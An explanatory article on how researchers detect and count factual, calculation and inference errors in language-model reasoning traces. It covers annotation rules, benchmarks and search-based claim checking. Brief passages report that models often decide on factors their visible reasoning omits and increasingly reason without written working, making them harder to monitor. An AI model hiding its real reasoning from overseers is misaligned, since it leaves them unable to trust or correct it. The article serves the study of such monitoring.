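# Detecting and measuring factual errors inside language-model reasoning traces

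## What a reasoning trace is and what counts as an error in it

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes while it works on a question, before it gives its final answer. It can include recalled facts, calculations, guesses and revisions, some of which are false. A model can get a date or a subtraction wrong and still reach the right answer, either because it corrected the mistake or because the answer didn't depend on it. Anyone who checks only the answer will miss such errors. To find them, researchers have used human annotators, web searches, trained classifiers, other language models, calculators and signals from inside the model.

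Take the question of how old Marie Curie was when she received her second Nobel Prize. A model might write:

1. Marie Curie was born on 7 November 1867.
2. She won her first Nobel Prize in 1903, in chemistry.
3. She won her second in 1911.
4. 1911 minus 1867 is 46.
5. Wait, it is 44.
6. The ceremony was on 10 December, after her birthday, so she was 44.

The answer, 44, is right. Step 2 is false because the 1903 prize was in physics (the chemistry prize came in 1911), and the model never corrects the error. Step 4 is also false, but the model corrects it one line later.

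### Where traces come from

A reasoning trace is ordinary model output. As the software developer Armin Ronacher explained in August 2026, the model writes its working into a scratchpad that forms part of its response. In gpt-oss, a model from OpenAI, a marker opens an "analysis" channel, the working follows, and another marker opens a "final" channel for the answer. Software splits the output at the markers. The model produces both parts in the same way, so there is no special reason to believe a statement because it appears in the scratchpad.

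*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that models came to write traces. The older way is prompting. A user adds "Let's think step by step" to the question, or first shows the model a few worked examples, and the model writes out intermediate steps. The newer way is training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write a trace without being asked. Wang and colleagues see no obvious difference in structure between most of these models and earlier chat models, and the main change was in how they were trained.

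Much of that training is reinforcement learning: the model attempts many questions, and the training process makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely in future. The reward can attach to different things. A process reward model scores each step of the trace, while an outcome reward model gives one score to the whole output. Since DeepSeek-R1, according to Wang and colleagues, a common choice has been a "verifiable reward", which comes from a simple fixed function rather than a model and is usually binary and based on the outcome. Write *T* for the trace, *A* for the model's answer and *A\** for the reference answer, meaning the answer that the trainers hold to be correct. In its plainest form the reward is then

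R(T, A) = 1 if A = A\*, and 0 otherwise.

*T* does not appear on the right-hand side, so two traces that end in the same answer receive the same reward, no matter how many false statements either one contains.

Group relative policy optimization, the training method that Wang and colleagues say is usually paired with verifiable rewards, compares several attempts at one question. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the Curie question and six end in 44, the correct answer. The average reward is 0.75, so each correct attempt scores 0.25 above average, and the update raises the probability of all the text in it. If one of the six is the trace above, the update also raises the probability of "in chemistry".

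Training still penalizes uncorrected arithmetic slips indirectly. If the model had not caught the 46 in step 4, it would have answered 46 and received no reward. Over many questions, this discourages uncorrected slips, but training can achieve that equally well by teaching the model to correct slips or to avoid making them. The chemistry claim brings no such penalty because the answer is the same either way. This kind of training leaves alone false statements that do not affect the answer, and checking the answer cannot reveal them either.

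This does not show that outcome-based training makes models less truthful overall. Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models on factual questions. But Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, examined 58 sources for a controlled comparison in which one specified change improved reasoning and damaged factual reliability, and found none that established this. In one comparison of 12 pairs of systems, the four that combined reinforcement learning with earlier training on worked demonstrations improved on both sets of factual questions, while the three that used reinforcement learning alone got worse on one set. The data, rewards and training methods all varied together, so the comparison cannot show which of them was responsible. These comparisons also cover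 only the facts in final answers, so they don't show how many false statements the traces contained.

### Kinds of error

A **factual error**, like the one in step 2, is a false claim about the world, whether the model misremembered something or made it up. A **calculation error** is a wrong result for an arithmetic or algebraic operation, like the 46 in step 4. An **invalid inference** is a conclusion that does not follow from its premises.

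Invalid inferences are harder to identify, because the conclusion may still be true. Suppose the model had stopped at step 5 and answered 44. The subtraction and the answer would both be correct, but the inference would be invalid without the birthday, which the model adds only in step 6. A person born in December 1867 would still have been 43 for most of 1911.

Yu and colleagues work through two real traces, one with errors in calculation and one with an error in inference. In the first, the model needed the remainder when 1024 is divided by 33 and wrote 29 instead of 1. It got three more remainders wrong and then multiplied the wrong values together, so correcting only the last number would have left the derivation faulty. The second trace dealt with a puzzle about which pieces of information are enough to identify a two-digit number. Two of the statements gave the same information, that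 one digit exceeds the other by one, but the model concluded that the two together were sufficient. That conclusion did not follow from the statements, although the step contained no arithmetic error.

Yu and colleagues classify arithmetic slips as faulty inference, which they distinguish from unsupported premises. They separate the two because someone repairing the trace has to return to a source to fix a bad premise and to the working to fix a bad inference. Making calculation errors a third category helps with detection, because a machine can check "1911 minus 1867" without interpreting the rest of the trace.

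Some errors are hard to classify under any scheme. Yu and colleagues describe models that were asked to color the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same color. The models invented connections that were not in the question, then reasoned coherently from the wrong graph. These false premises misstate the question rather than the outside world, so comparing the trace with the prompt would expose them but a web search would not.

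### True, supported, or revealing

Whether a statement is true and whether a supplied document supports it are separate questions. The user might have attached a short biography of Curie and asked the model to work only from that. If the biography omits her date of birth, step 1 is true but unsupported. If a misprint lists the 1903 prize as chemistry, step 2 is supported but false. Yu and colleagues call the two properties factuality and source faithfulness.

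The word "hallucination" is used for both false statements and unsupported ones. Yu and colleagues use it for content that lacks support under whatever standard the task sets, so a true statement from outside the designated document can count. Wang and colleagues use it for output that seems plausible but is inconsistent with the input, the context or the facts. A published "hallucination rate" might therefore cover falsehoods, unsupported statements or a mixture, and it means little unless the reader knows which.

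A trace has what Yu and colleagues call process faithfulness if it shows what actually determined the answer. A trace can pass a fact-check without having this property. For example, a model might have recalled "44" directly from its training data and written out the subtraction without using it, in which case every line could be true but the trace would mislead readers about how the model got its answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models very often decide on the basis of factors they do not mention in their visible thinking. Testing for process faithfulness requires changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes with it, while fact-checking a trace requires no such experiment.

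### What to count

Even when the truth about Marie Curie is known, the error rate for her trace depends first on the unit being labeled. An evaluator can label the whole trace, each step, or each claim, where a claim is a single statement that can be true or false without the rest of the text. On a natural reading, the six steps contain nine claims. Step 2 has two (the year and the subject), step 6 has three (the date of the ceremony, its timing after the birthday, and the age), and the others have one each.

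The figure also depends on abandoned claims, which are statements the model later retracts, corrects or stops using. Step 4 is an abandoned claim, but step 2 is not, because the model never relied on it or contradicted it.

| Unit | Error rate with every false statement counted | Error rate with abandoned claims left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Step | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
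| Claim | 2 of 9 (22%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |

None of these figures is wrong. A developer measuring how often a model produces false statements has reason to count the 46, while someone concerned with what a reader will take away from the trace has reason to ignore it, because the next line retracts it. In long traces with many retractions, this choice can change the error rate considerably. An error count also doesn't measure how much the errors matter. Yu and colleagues point out that a long failed branch can be harmless if the model discards it, while a single unsupported premise can be serious even when no later step uses it.

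The evaluator has to decide how to divide the text into steps. Suppose the model wrote steps 4 and 5 of the Curie trace in one paragraph ("1911 minus 1867 is 46, wait, it is 44"). If the evaluator splits the trace by paragraph, it now has five steps, and one of them contains both a mistake and its correction. Annotators will disagree about whether that step is false. Yu and colleagues warn that merging a correct operation with a faulty one blurs the location of the first error, though the model has behaved no differently. Annotators can also disagree when the division is fixed. The two in that study agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none, in 41 of 48 traces.

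A checker may be unable to verify some statements. Suppose it confirms Curie's date of birth and both prizes but finds no source for the date of the ceremony in step 6, which is true. If unverified steps count as errors, the trace has three errors in six steps. If they count as correct, it has two in six, and if they are left out, two in five. Yu and colleagues recommend a separate label, "unknown", and insist that it is not a favorable verdict. They also observe that the meaning of a missing source depends on the task. If the model was supposed to rely on a supplied document, a lack of support in that document is itself a failure. In an open web search, failing to find a source does not establish that the claim is false.

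### Scoring a detector

Detection means determining whether a trace contains an error. Localization means identifying which step contains it, and researchers often look for the first false step. In the Curie trace, that is step 2. A method that only checks arithmetic would report step 4, correctly detecting that the trace contains an error but missing the first one. The same problem can occur whenever an early step remains unverified, so Yu and colleagues define their first-error marker as the earliest *confirmed* failure, which may not be the earliest actual one.

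Suppose a detector labels each step separately and flags steps 4 and 5, which come just before and after "Wait", but the false steps are 2 and 4.

- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of truly erroneous items that the detector flags. It caught step 4 and missed step 2, so its sensitivity is 1/2.
- **Specificity** is the share of error-free items that it leaves alone. Of the four true steps (1, 3, 5 and 6) it wrongly flagged one, so its specificity is 3/4.
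- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the two, here 0.625. Chance is 0.5.

Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, can be misleading. This detector labels four of the six steps correctly, but so does a detector that never flags anything, since four of the six steps are true. The second detector is useless, and its balanced accuracy of 0.5 reflects this, because its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1. A detector that flags every step also scores 0.5.

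The flag rate is the share of items that a detector marks as erroneous, and it differs from the true error rate unless false alarms and missed errors happen to balance. Here they do. The detector flagged two of the six steps and two are false, so the rates are equal even though one of the flags is wrong. The rates usually differ, and the gap can be large when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 traces contain an error, and a detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8 each. It flags 40 of the 50 bad traces and 190 of the 950 good ones. Its flag rate is 23%, while the true rate is 5%, and more than four in five flags are false alarms. Estimating an error rate from a detector's flags therefore requires knowing its sensitivity and specificity on similar traces and correcting for them.

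### What an evaluator can see

All of this assumes that the evaluator has the trace, but often they do not. Yu and colleagues distinguish a full trace, a summary that includes selected claims, and a hidden trace, which the evaluator does not see.

The large American developers mostly offer summaries of their models' reasoning. Anthropic's documentation states that the thinking text its interface returns is a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and that a setting can omit even the summary. The interface also returns the full reasoning in encrypted form. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, the company hides the raw reasoning and offers a summary on request. Full traces are easier to get from other models or from older ones. OpenAI wanted to compare its own models with outside models that had a complete chain of thought, so it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek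 R1 model and Kimi K2 Thinking. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide for customers who run Claude on Amazon's servers, also lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full thinking, and tells customers who want the same from Claude 4 models to contact their account team.

A summary of a trace is a poor substitute for the trace itself when checking for errors. A fair summary of the Curie trace might read, "Worked out her age from her date of birth and the date of the 1911 ceremony." That sentence is true but omits both errors. A summary can also introduce a mistake that the original did not contain. When the trace is hidden, an evaluator can still check the answer against outside evidence and look at any recorded actions the model took, such as searches, but cannot assess individual steps. Yu and colleagues would mark those steps "unknown", not "correct". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published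 with its GPT-6 Astra model, describes internal monitoring that covers full chains of thought. For the strongest closed models, then, the raw trace can largely be checked only by the developer and those it gives access.

There is also less that a model needs to write down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. One of them is the need for visible working on hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, gives the figures for mathematics. With no written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models that the institute had tested earlier, the limit was problems of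 about 6 minutes. (Both times are estimates of difficulty, not of how long the model took.)

The trend looks likely to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without a written trace as their perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, falls. Developers lower perplexity with each generation, because the first stage of training is meant to improve prediction.

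Counting errors in traces can therefore miss errors that a model doesn't write down. A model that answers the question about Marie Curie with "44", without writing out any steps, makes a single claim, which is true. Its measured error rate would be zero even if it associates the 1903 prize with chemistry, compared with two false steps in six for the model that showed its work.

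## Human annotation of reasoning steps

The most direct way to find errors in a trace is to have people read it and mark what is wrong. Researchers also often score automatic methods, such as classifiers and judges, by how well they agree with human labels, so mistakes and arbitrary choices in the labels affect the scores.

### Cutting up the text and writing the rules

Two datasets of mathematical solutions set the pattern for annotating reasoning steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, which OpenAI collected to train a process reward model. It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024) introduced a test set of 3,400 solutions, which Alibaba built to measure how well a model can find the first mistake in a solution.

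The two projects divided their solutions into steps differently. Lightman and colleagues trained their solution-writing model, a version of GPT-4, to start each step on a new line. Zheng and colleagues used solutions from twelve open models, some of which broke the text into fragments while others packed several operations into one paragraph. They deleted all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they discarded any solution whose final answer had changed.

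PRM800K's annotators called a step positive if it was correct and moved toward the solution, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For nearly all of the dataset they stopped at the first negative step, so in the Curie trace they would accept step 1, reject step 2 and never check the 46 in step 4. ProcessBench's annotators gave only the number of the first faulty step, or −1 if they found none. Zheng and colleagues chose this format because it is debatable whether steps that build on an error are correct. For example, if a step finds x = 2 where the right value is 3, later steps may apply valid algebra to the wrong number.

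Other projects label the later steps too, and their choice of rule changes the error count. Suppose a ten-step solution has an error in step 3, and steps 4 to 10 work correctly from the wrong number. Under PRM800K's rule, one of three labeled steps is wrong. *AutoPRM* (2024) counts everything after the first significant error as incorrect, which makes eight of the ten steps wrong. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also counts eight, because it treats any step derived from a mistake as a mistake. An annotator who judged each step only on its own algebra would find one wrong step in ten.

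Annotators of long traces also need a rule for false starts. *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, told annotators to mark an error only once the agent had settled on a flawed direction, so a wrong hypothesis that the agent was only exploring did not count. For physics solutions, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) did not penalize trying an approach and dropping it, but counted a false statement made along the way as an error. Curie's 46 is an error under the physics rule but probably not under *TrajAudit*'s.

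Annotators can disagree or be careless. Lightman and colleagues hired only annotators who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. During the work, they mixed in more test questions and removed annotators whose quality dropped. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts and, if needed, added a fourth and then a fifth until three agreed. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three of the five agreed.

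### Separating facts from inferences

Solutions to mathematics problems contain few claims about the outside world. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a dataset built at Google that was an early attempt to label traces that do make such claims. The questions ranged from sports trivia to rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Three models, now long outdated (Flan-PaLM-540B, GPT-3 and Flan-UL2-20B), wrote the answers, and each sentence counted as a step.

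Annotators first marked whether each step was relevant and what type it was. An "attribution step" brings in outside knowledge that needs a source, a "logic step" infers something from earlier steps, and some steps do both. In the Curie trace, step 2 is an attribution step, step 4 is a logic step and step 6 is both. The annotators then judged only the logic, assuming that every stated fact was true. One example gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas is bigger. This inference counts as correct even though the Texas figure is badly wrong.

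Jacovi and colleagues had annotators check facts separately from logic because reading a source closely and following an argument require different kinds of attention, which can interfere with each other. To check the facts, an annotator compared each attribution step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and marked it as fully supported, partially supported, contradicted or unsupported. A different person could judge the logic.

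Five annotators labeled each item. The main part of the dataset has 1,002 answers with 3,360 steps. In that part, 87.5% of the logic steps were correct, but only 43.8% of the attribution steps had full support, and 38.6% had none. Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 of the unsupported steps by hand and found that 19 were false and 21 were true. For 13 of the true ones, the paragraph was relevant but the reader needed other information, such as that "ACM" stands for the Association for Computing Machinery. Reporting the 38.6% as a rate of factual error would therefore roughly double the real figure for the unsupported steps.

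### Labeling long traces

REVEAL's answers average 3.4 steps, far shorter than a reasoning model's output. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 longer traces in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They came from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, early models similar to OpenAI's o1 that newer models have since overtaken.

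Splitting a long reasoning trace at every blank line produces more steps than a person can reasonably label. He et al. therefore had GPT-4 group the steps into sections, one for each sub-task, such as analyzing the problem or verifying a result. The average trace had 16 sections and the longest had 53. For every section, annotators recorded whether it introduced a new strategy, whether it was useful, whether it contained an error, and whether the model reflected on its work there. If they found an error, they also noted the step where it first occurred, explained it, and wrote a correction.

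In mathematics, the most common error was faulty reasoning (25.3%), followed by misunderstanding (15.7%) and calculation errors (15.4%), which include misapplied formulas and wrong units as well as arithmetic mistakes. In physics, chemistry and biology, misunderstandings made up 20.4% of errors, while knowledge errors and reasoning errors each made up 17.3%. Calculation errors accounted for 17.9% of the errors in QwQ's traces but only 3.1% in DeepSeek-R1's.

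These are shares of the errors that annotators found, so they don't measure how often a trace goes wrong. He and colleagues had used automatic checks to select traces that were likely to contain errors, so that annotators would not spend time on clean ones. This selection also affects their finding that about 68% of the models' reflections were useless. They counted a reflection as effective only if it led to the right answer, and a sample chosen for probable failures will contain fewer such reflections.

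### How closely models match the human labels

REVEAL, ProcessBench and DeltaBench all tested whether models could reproduce the human labels, and all three reported an F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of two percentages *a* and *b*, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is low if either of them is low. The three papers calculate it differently, so a model's score on one dataset is a poor guide to its score on another. In ProcessBench, *a* is the share of faulty solutions for which the model names the correct first error, and *b* is the share of sound solutions it accepts. REVEAL and DeltaBench use the more common definition, in which *a* is sensitivity and *b* is precision, the share of flags that are right. REVEAL then averages over the types of label and DeltaBench over traces.

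On REVEAL, checking a fact against a supplied paragraph was easier than checking logic. A small classifier trained to compare pairs of texts scored 88.4 on facts, ahead of much larger models, but only 47.3 on logic. PaLM-2-L scored highest on logic, at 77.6. GPT-3 tended to call everything correct, so on logic it scored 86.7 for recognizing correct steps but 32.2 for recognizing incorrect ones, an average of 59.4. Judging each step separately and combining the verdicts worked much better than asking for one verdict on the whole answer, raising GPT-3's score from 35.6 to 71.9.

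On ProcessBench, OpenAI's o1-mini scored highest in 2024 with 87.9, followed by QwQ-32B-Preview with 71.5 and GPT-4o with 61.9. The best process reward model, which Zheng and colleagues had trained on PRM800K, scored 56.5. Another, Math-Shepherd, scored 31.5. Its training labels came from estimating how often solutions continued from a given step reached the right answer, which can happen quite often even when the step is false. The two models differ in more than their labels, but a later comparison of process reward models on ProcessBench had a similar result. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the strongest overall was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained with additional large-scale step supervision, and a model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very badly.

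DeltaBench produced a different ranking. GPT-4-turbo came first with an F1 of only 40.8. It found 57% of the faulty sections, but nearly two-thirds of its flags were wrong. The best process reward model scored 29.2, and o1-mini, the leader on ProcessBench, scored 19.9. Finding every faulty section in a long trace is harder than finding the first faulty step in a short one, but that doesn't explain why o1-mini fell behind models it had beaten on ProcessBench. He et al. examined the failures of some weaker performers and found that o1-preview, a sibling of o1-mini, often assumed a trace was correct without properly evaluating it and sometimes did not follow the critique instructions. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect how these models responded to the prompt rather than an inability to recognize the errors.

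Most models were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting poor choices of strategy (DeepSeek-V3 scored 36 on the first and 23 on the second). Scores for the prompted models fell as traces got longer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on other models' traces.

Hard2Verify tests error detection on harder mathematics. Pandit and colleagues took 80 recent problems from Olympiads and similar competitions, most of which require open-ended solutions such as proofs, and collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as incorrect. Models that had done reasonably well on ProcessBench did much worse on Hard2Verify. The scores below use the same F1 formula for finding the first error, but the two prompted models had an advantage on ProcessBench, where their answers were decided by majority vote over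 eight attempts.

| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |

The weaker models marked nearly every step as correct. Llama's F1 of 2.5 and balanced accuracy of 49.4% imply that it accepted about 98% of the error-free solutions and located the first error in about 1% of the faulty ones. GPT-5, which had also written some of the solutions, was the best of the 29 models, with an F1 of 69.7 for finding the first error and a balanced accuracy of 86.5% when labeling every step. Much stronger models have come out since, so GPT-5's scores are not the best a model can do in late 2026.

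### Where annotators disagree

Raw agreement looks impressive when most steps are correct. If two people each mark a random 10% of steps as wrong, they will still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Two annotators who agreed on 90% of the steps in this example would have a kappa of 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for larger groups. Jacovi and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 for attribution steps and 0.46 for logic steps, well above chance but far from consensus. Agreement can be higher on a narrower task. In *GRACE* (2026), pairs of annotators who judged whether each step was faithful to a supplied text reached a kappa of 0.82.

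Annotators agree less when they must also locate the error. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairwise agreement was 0.859 on whether a trace contained an error and 0.434 on the exact step. ProcessBench shows a similar pattern. On its hardest problems, which come from Omni-MATH, the first three annotators were unanimous for 80.1% of the solutions labeled error-free and 47.8% of those labeled faulty, where they had to pick the same step.

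Some of this gap comes from chance agreement. Two people guessing "error" or "no error" at random agree half the time, while two people guessing among ten steps agree a tenth of the time. Annotators who know that the final answer is wrong can also infer that there is an error somewhere, but not which step contains it.

Annotators can also disagree because it is not always clear which error comes first. If one step leaves out a condition, the next relies on it, and a third states something false, annotators who agree about the mathematics can still choose different steps. ProcessBench's rules count a missing condition or justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution. Yeadon and colleagues do not count a plausible claim as false merely because its justification is incomplete, so they might place the first error two steps later in the same solution. In their pilot, exploratory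 reasoning, the false starts discussed above, caused the most disagreement.

Jacovi and colleagues examined each disputed step in REVEAL. About a quarter of the disputed attribution steps depended on background knowledge, such as whether an animal described as having prey can be called a predator. Nearly as many depended on where to draw the boundary between two labels. Among the disputed logic steps, 42% involved a calculation or unit conversion that was hard to verify, which suggests that a calculator would have settled some of them.

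How researchers handle disputed items affects every later score. Jacovi and colleagues moved 18% of their answers into a separate set and tested models only on the rest. ProcessBench discards its unresolved solutions, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these may include especially hard problems. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which concerns the action logs of AI agents, reports a near-perfect kappa of 0.91 for the critical step on one of its subsets, but it calculates agreement only on logs where at least two of the three annotators had agreed. Scores on filtered sets like these probably overstate how well a detector would do on everything a model writes.

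### Showing annotators the answer

Zheng and colleagues hired experts with doctoral-level mathematics and found that even they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves. They gave the annotators reference solutions but told them to verify each step anyway. Pandit and colleagues also provided official solutions. Lightman and colleagues gave their annotators the final answer but not the worked solution, which they worried would bias people toward one path.

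That worry is reasonable, since a valid but unusual approach can look like a mistake to someone holding the standard one. The final answer alone can also influence annotators, who will keep looking for an error if they know the answer is wrong and may read more quickly if it is correct. The effect of quicker reading can't have been overwhelming in ProcessBench, whose annotators still found errors in about half of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers. Measuring either effect properly would require two groups to label the same traces, one with the reference and one without.

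The reference answer can also be wrong. When Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from a well-known benchmark, they found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A correct trace would appear to fail on such a question, and annotators would search it for an error that did not exist. As a partial safeguard, ProcessBench discards a solution if its final answer disagrees with the reference but the annotators find no error. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, mostly on Olympiad-level problems. The rule removes some correct solutions that were marked as failures because the reference was wrong, but it does not help when annotators trust the reference and report an error that isn't there.

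### Cost, and what it buys

Labeling one step for REVEAL took 5 to 10 minutes. With five annotators and 3.4 steps per answer, a single short answer took about 1.5 to 3 hours of work. Annotating Hard2Verify took over 500 hours, or about 2.5 hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. DeltaBench cost about $15 per trace and assigned each trace to three annotators and two reviewers. If that figure covers all five, each earned about $3 for working through several thousand tokens of technical reasoning, which seems too little to pay for the kind of scrutiny that Hard2Verify's solutions received.

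Paying human experts gets researchers judgments that a calculator or search engine can't supply. The experts who labeled Hard2Verify had to decide whether each lemma in a proof was stated correctly, applied to the problem, and was justified well enough to use. Language models can also make these judgments, and the best now do so well, but human labels provide a check from outside the models. If one model's labels become the standard, a high score for another model shows only that the two agree, and both may miss the same errors.

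Human annotation is expensive, so many projects now have models label the traces first, which makes the human labels less independent. For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, two language models labeled every trace. People audited only a sample of the traces on which the models fully agreed, and the two human reviewers agreed with each other on the position of errors more than 95% of the time. However, if reviewers see the models' labels before judging a trace themselves, they may agree because both accepted those labels. To measure this anchoring, *TRAJDEBUG* reports how often the model's proposed step matched the final human label, but a high match rate could mean either that the annotators deferred to the model or that the model was right.

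## Checking extracted claims against search results

Many false statements in a trace concern facts that anyone can look up, and a language model with a search engine can check them far more cheaply than human annotators can. Researchers first developed this method for finished answers. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a model-written biography into short statements and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SAFE, which has a language model query Google Search instead of relying on one fixed source.

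A finished answer consists mostly of assertions, but a reasoning trace also contains plans, guesses, arithmetic and statements that the model later retracts. Anyone checking a trace must therefore first decide which parts count as claims.

### From trace to verdict

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, describe a complete pipeline for traces. They wanted to know why reasoning helps a model answer simple factual questions, and whether the facts it recalls along the way are true. Their pipeline has five steps:

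1. A model reads the trace and lists every complete sentence that states a specific piece of information and makes sense by itself. The list leaves out bare names, interpretations of the question, plans ("Search engines are best for this") and steps in a reasoning process.
2. A second pass removes any claim whose whole content already appears in the question. A third removes claims that give away the answer, whether the correct answer or the one the model went on to give.
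3. Each remaining claim goes to a model with web search in a separate call, so the verdict on one claim cannot influence the next.
4. The model returns one of four verdicts: "correct", "incorrect", "illegal" (the claim makes no sense without more context) or "unknown" (the evidence is inconclusive). The last two are abstentions.
5. A trace with at least one incorrect claim counts as "hallucinated", and a trace whose claims are all correct counts as "clean".

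Step 2 had to remove the answer. Otherwise, a trace that stated a wrong answer would count as hallucinated for that reason alone, and the link between false facts and wrong answers would be partly true by definition. As a result, the pipeline does not check the trace's conclusion.

Here is what would probably happen to the nine claims in the Curie trace:

| Claim | Treatment | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
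| Marie Curie was born on 7 November 1867 | Searched | Correct |
| She won her first Nobel Prize in 1903 | Searched | Correct |
| Her first Nobel Prize was in chemistry | Searched | Incorrect |
| She won her second Nobel Prize in 1911 | Searched | Correct |
| 1911 minus 1867 is 46 | Dropped as a reasoning step | None |
| 1911 minus 1867 is 44 | Dropped as a reasoning step | None |
| The 1911 ceremony was on 10 December | Searched | Correct |
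| The ceremony came after her birthday | Dropped as a reasoning step | None |
| She was 44 | Dropped because it gives the answer | None |

The pipeline finds the false prize field and labels the trace hallucinated, with one false claim out of five. It doesn't search for the subtraction result, 46, because the method is designed for facts that have a source. Running the subtraction would check that number immediately.

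Sending the 46 to the verifier anyway would not be a reliable fix, at least with a small verifier. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that two small models built to compare claims with documents performed near chance on mathematical claims. The 7-billion-parameter model rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C because the document gave the temperature as 212°F. The 1-billion-parameter model correctly accepted the claim, but its reasoning trace equated 100°C with 100°F before converting it properly. Today's large models handle such conversions easily, but they do so by calculating, so the search adds nothing.

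### An audit of 200,000 traces

Gekhman and colleagues ran the pipeline on traces from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a 2025 Google model that newer ones have since overtaken. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions such as what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Another 1,000 came from four EntityQuestions templates, which ask for a product's maker, a musician's label, a book's author or a person's spouse. The model answered every question 100 times without search, producing 200,000 traces. The larger Gemini-2.5-Pro extracted the claims and removed those that gave away the answer, which the researchers considered the hardest parts. Gemini-2.5-Flash did the rest, including verification.

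The researchers discarded traces that contained no facts or had facts on which the verifier abstained. Among the rest, hallucinated traces ended in a correct answer less often than clean ones (26.4% versus 41.4% on SimpleQA-Verified, and 32.2% versus 71.1% on EntityQuestions). A gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question.

The paper does not report how many traces were clean, hallucinated or discarded, so we can't use its audit to estimate how often the model's traces contain false facts. An audit of this size could have supplied a good estimate. The closest available figures come from another experiment in the paper, where at least one of the 100 traces contained facts that were all correct for 975 of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and 961 of the EntityQuestions ones. Because one such trace was enough for a question to be counted, these figures are very little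 help in judging the typical trace.

Gekhman and colleagues estimated the verifier's accuracy at about 100%, excluding claims on which it abstained. They checked 20 facts by hand, ten labeled correct and ten labeled incorrect, and agreed with every label. This is encouraging, but 20 facts are too few to rule out a serious weakness. Suppose the verifier labels 900 of 1,000 facts correct and 100 incorrect, and that all 100 are false but so are 45 of the 900. The verifier has caught 100 of 145 false facts, a sensitivity of 69%, but a random check of ten of the 900 would find no mistakes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). The authors' check also covered only facts that had already been extracted, so it could not reveal anything the extraction step had missed or distorted.

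The discarding rule probably also changed the mix of traces. If the verifier has an independent 5% chance of abstaining on each fact, a trace with three facts has an 86% chance of staying in the audit, and one with 20 facts has a 36% chance. The surviving traces would then contain fewer claims than average, and so fewer chances for a false one. The rule can also discard proven errors. If the extractor had written "The ceremony was on 10 December" without saying which ceremony, the verifier could have returned "illegal", and the audit would have dropped the Curie trace despite its false claim about chemistry.

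### Flagging errors for a reader

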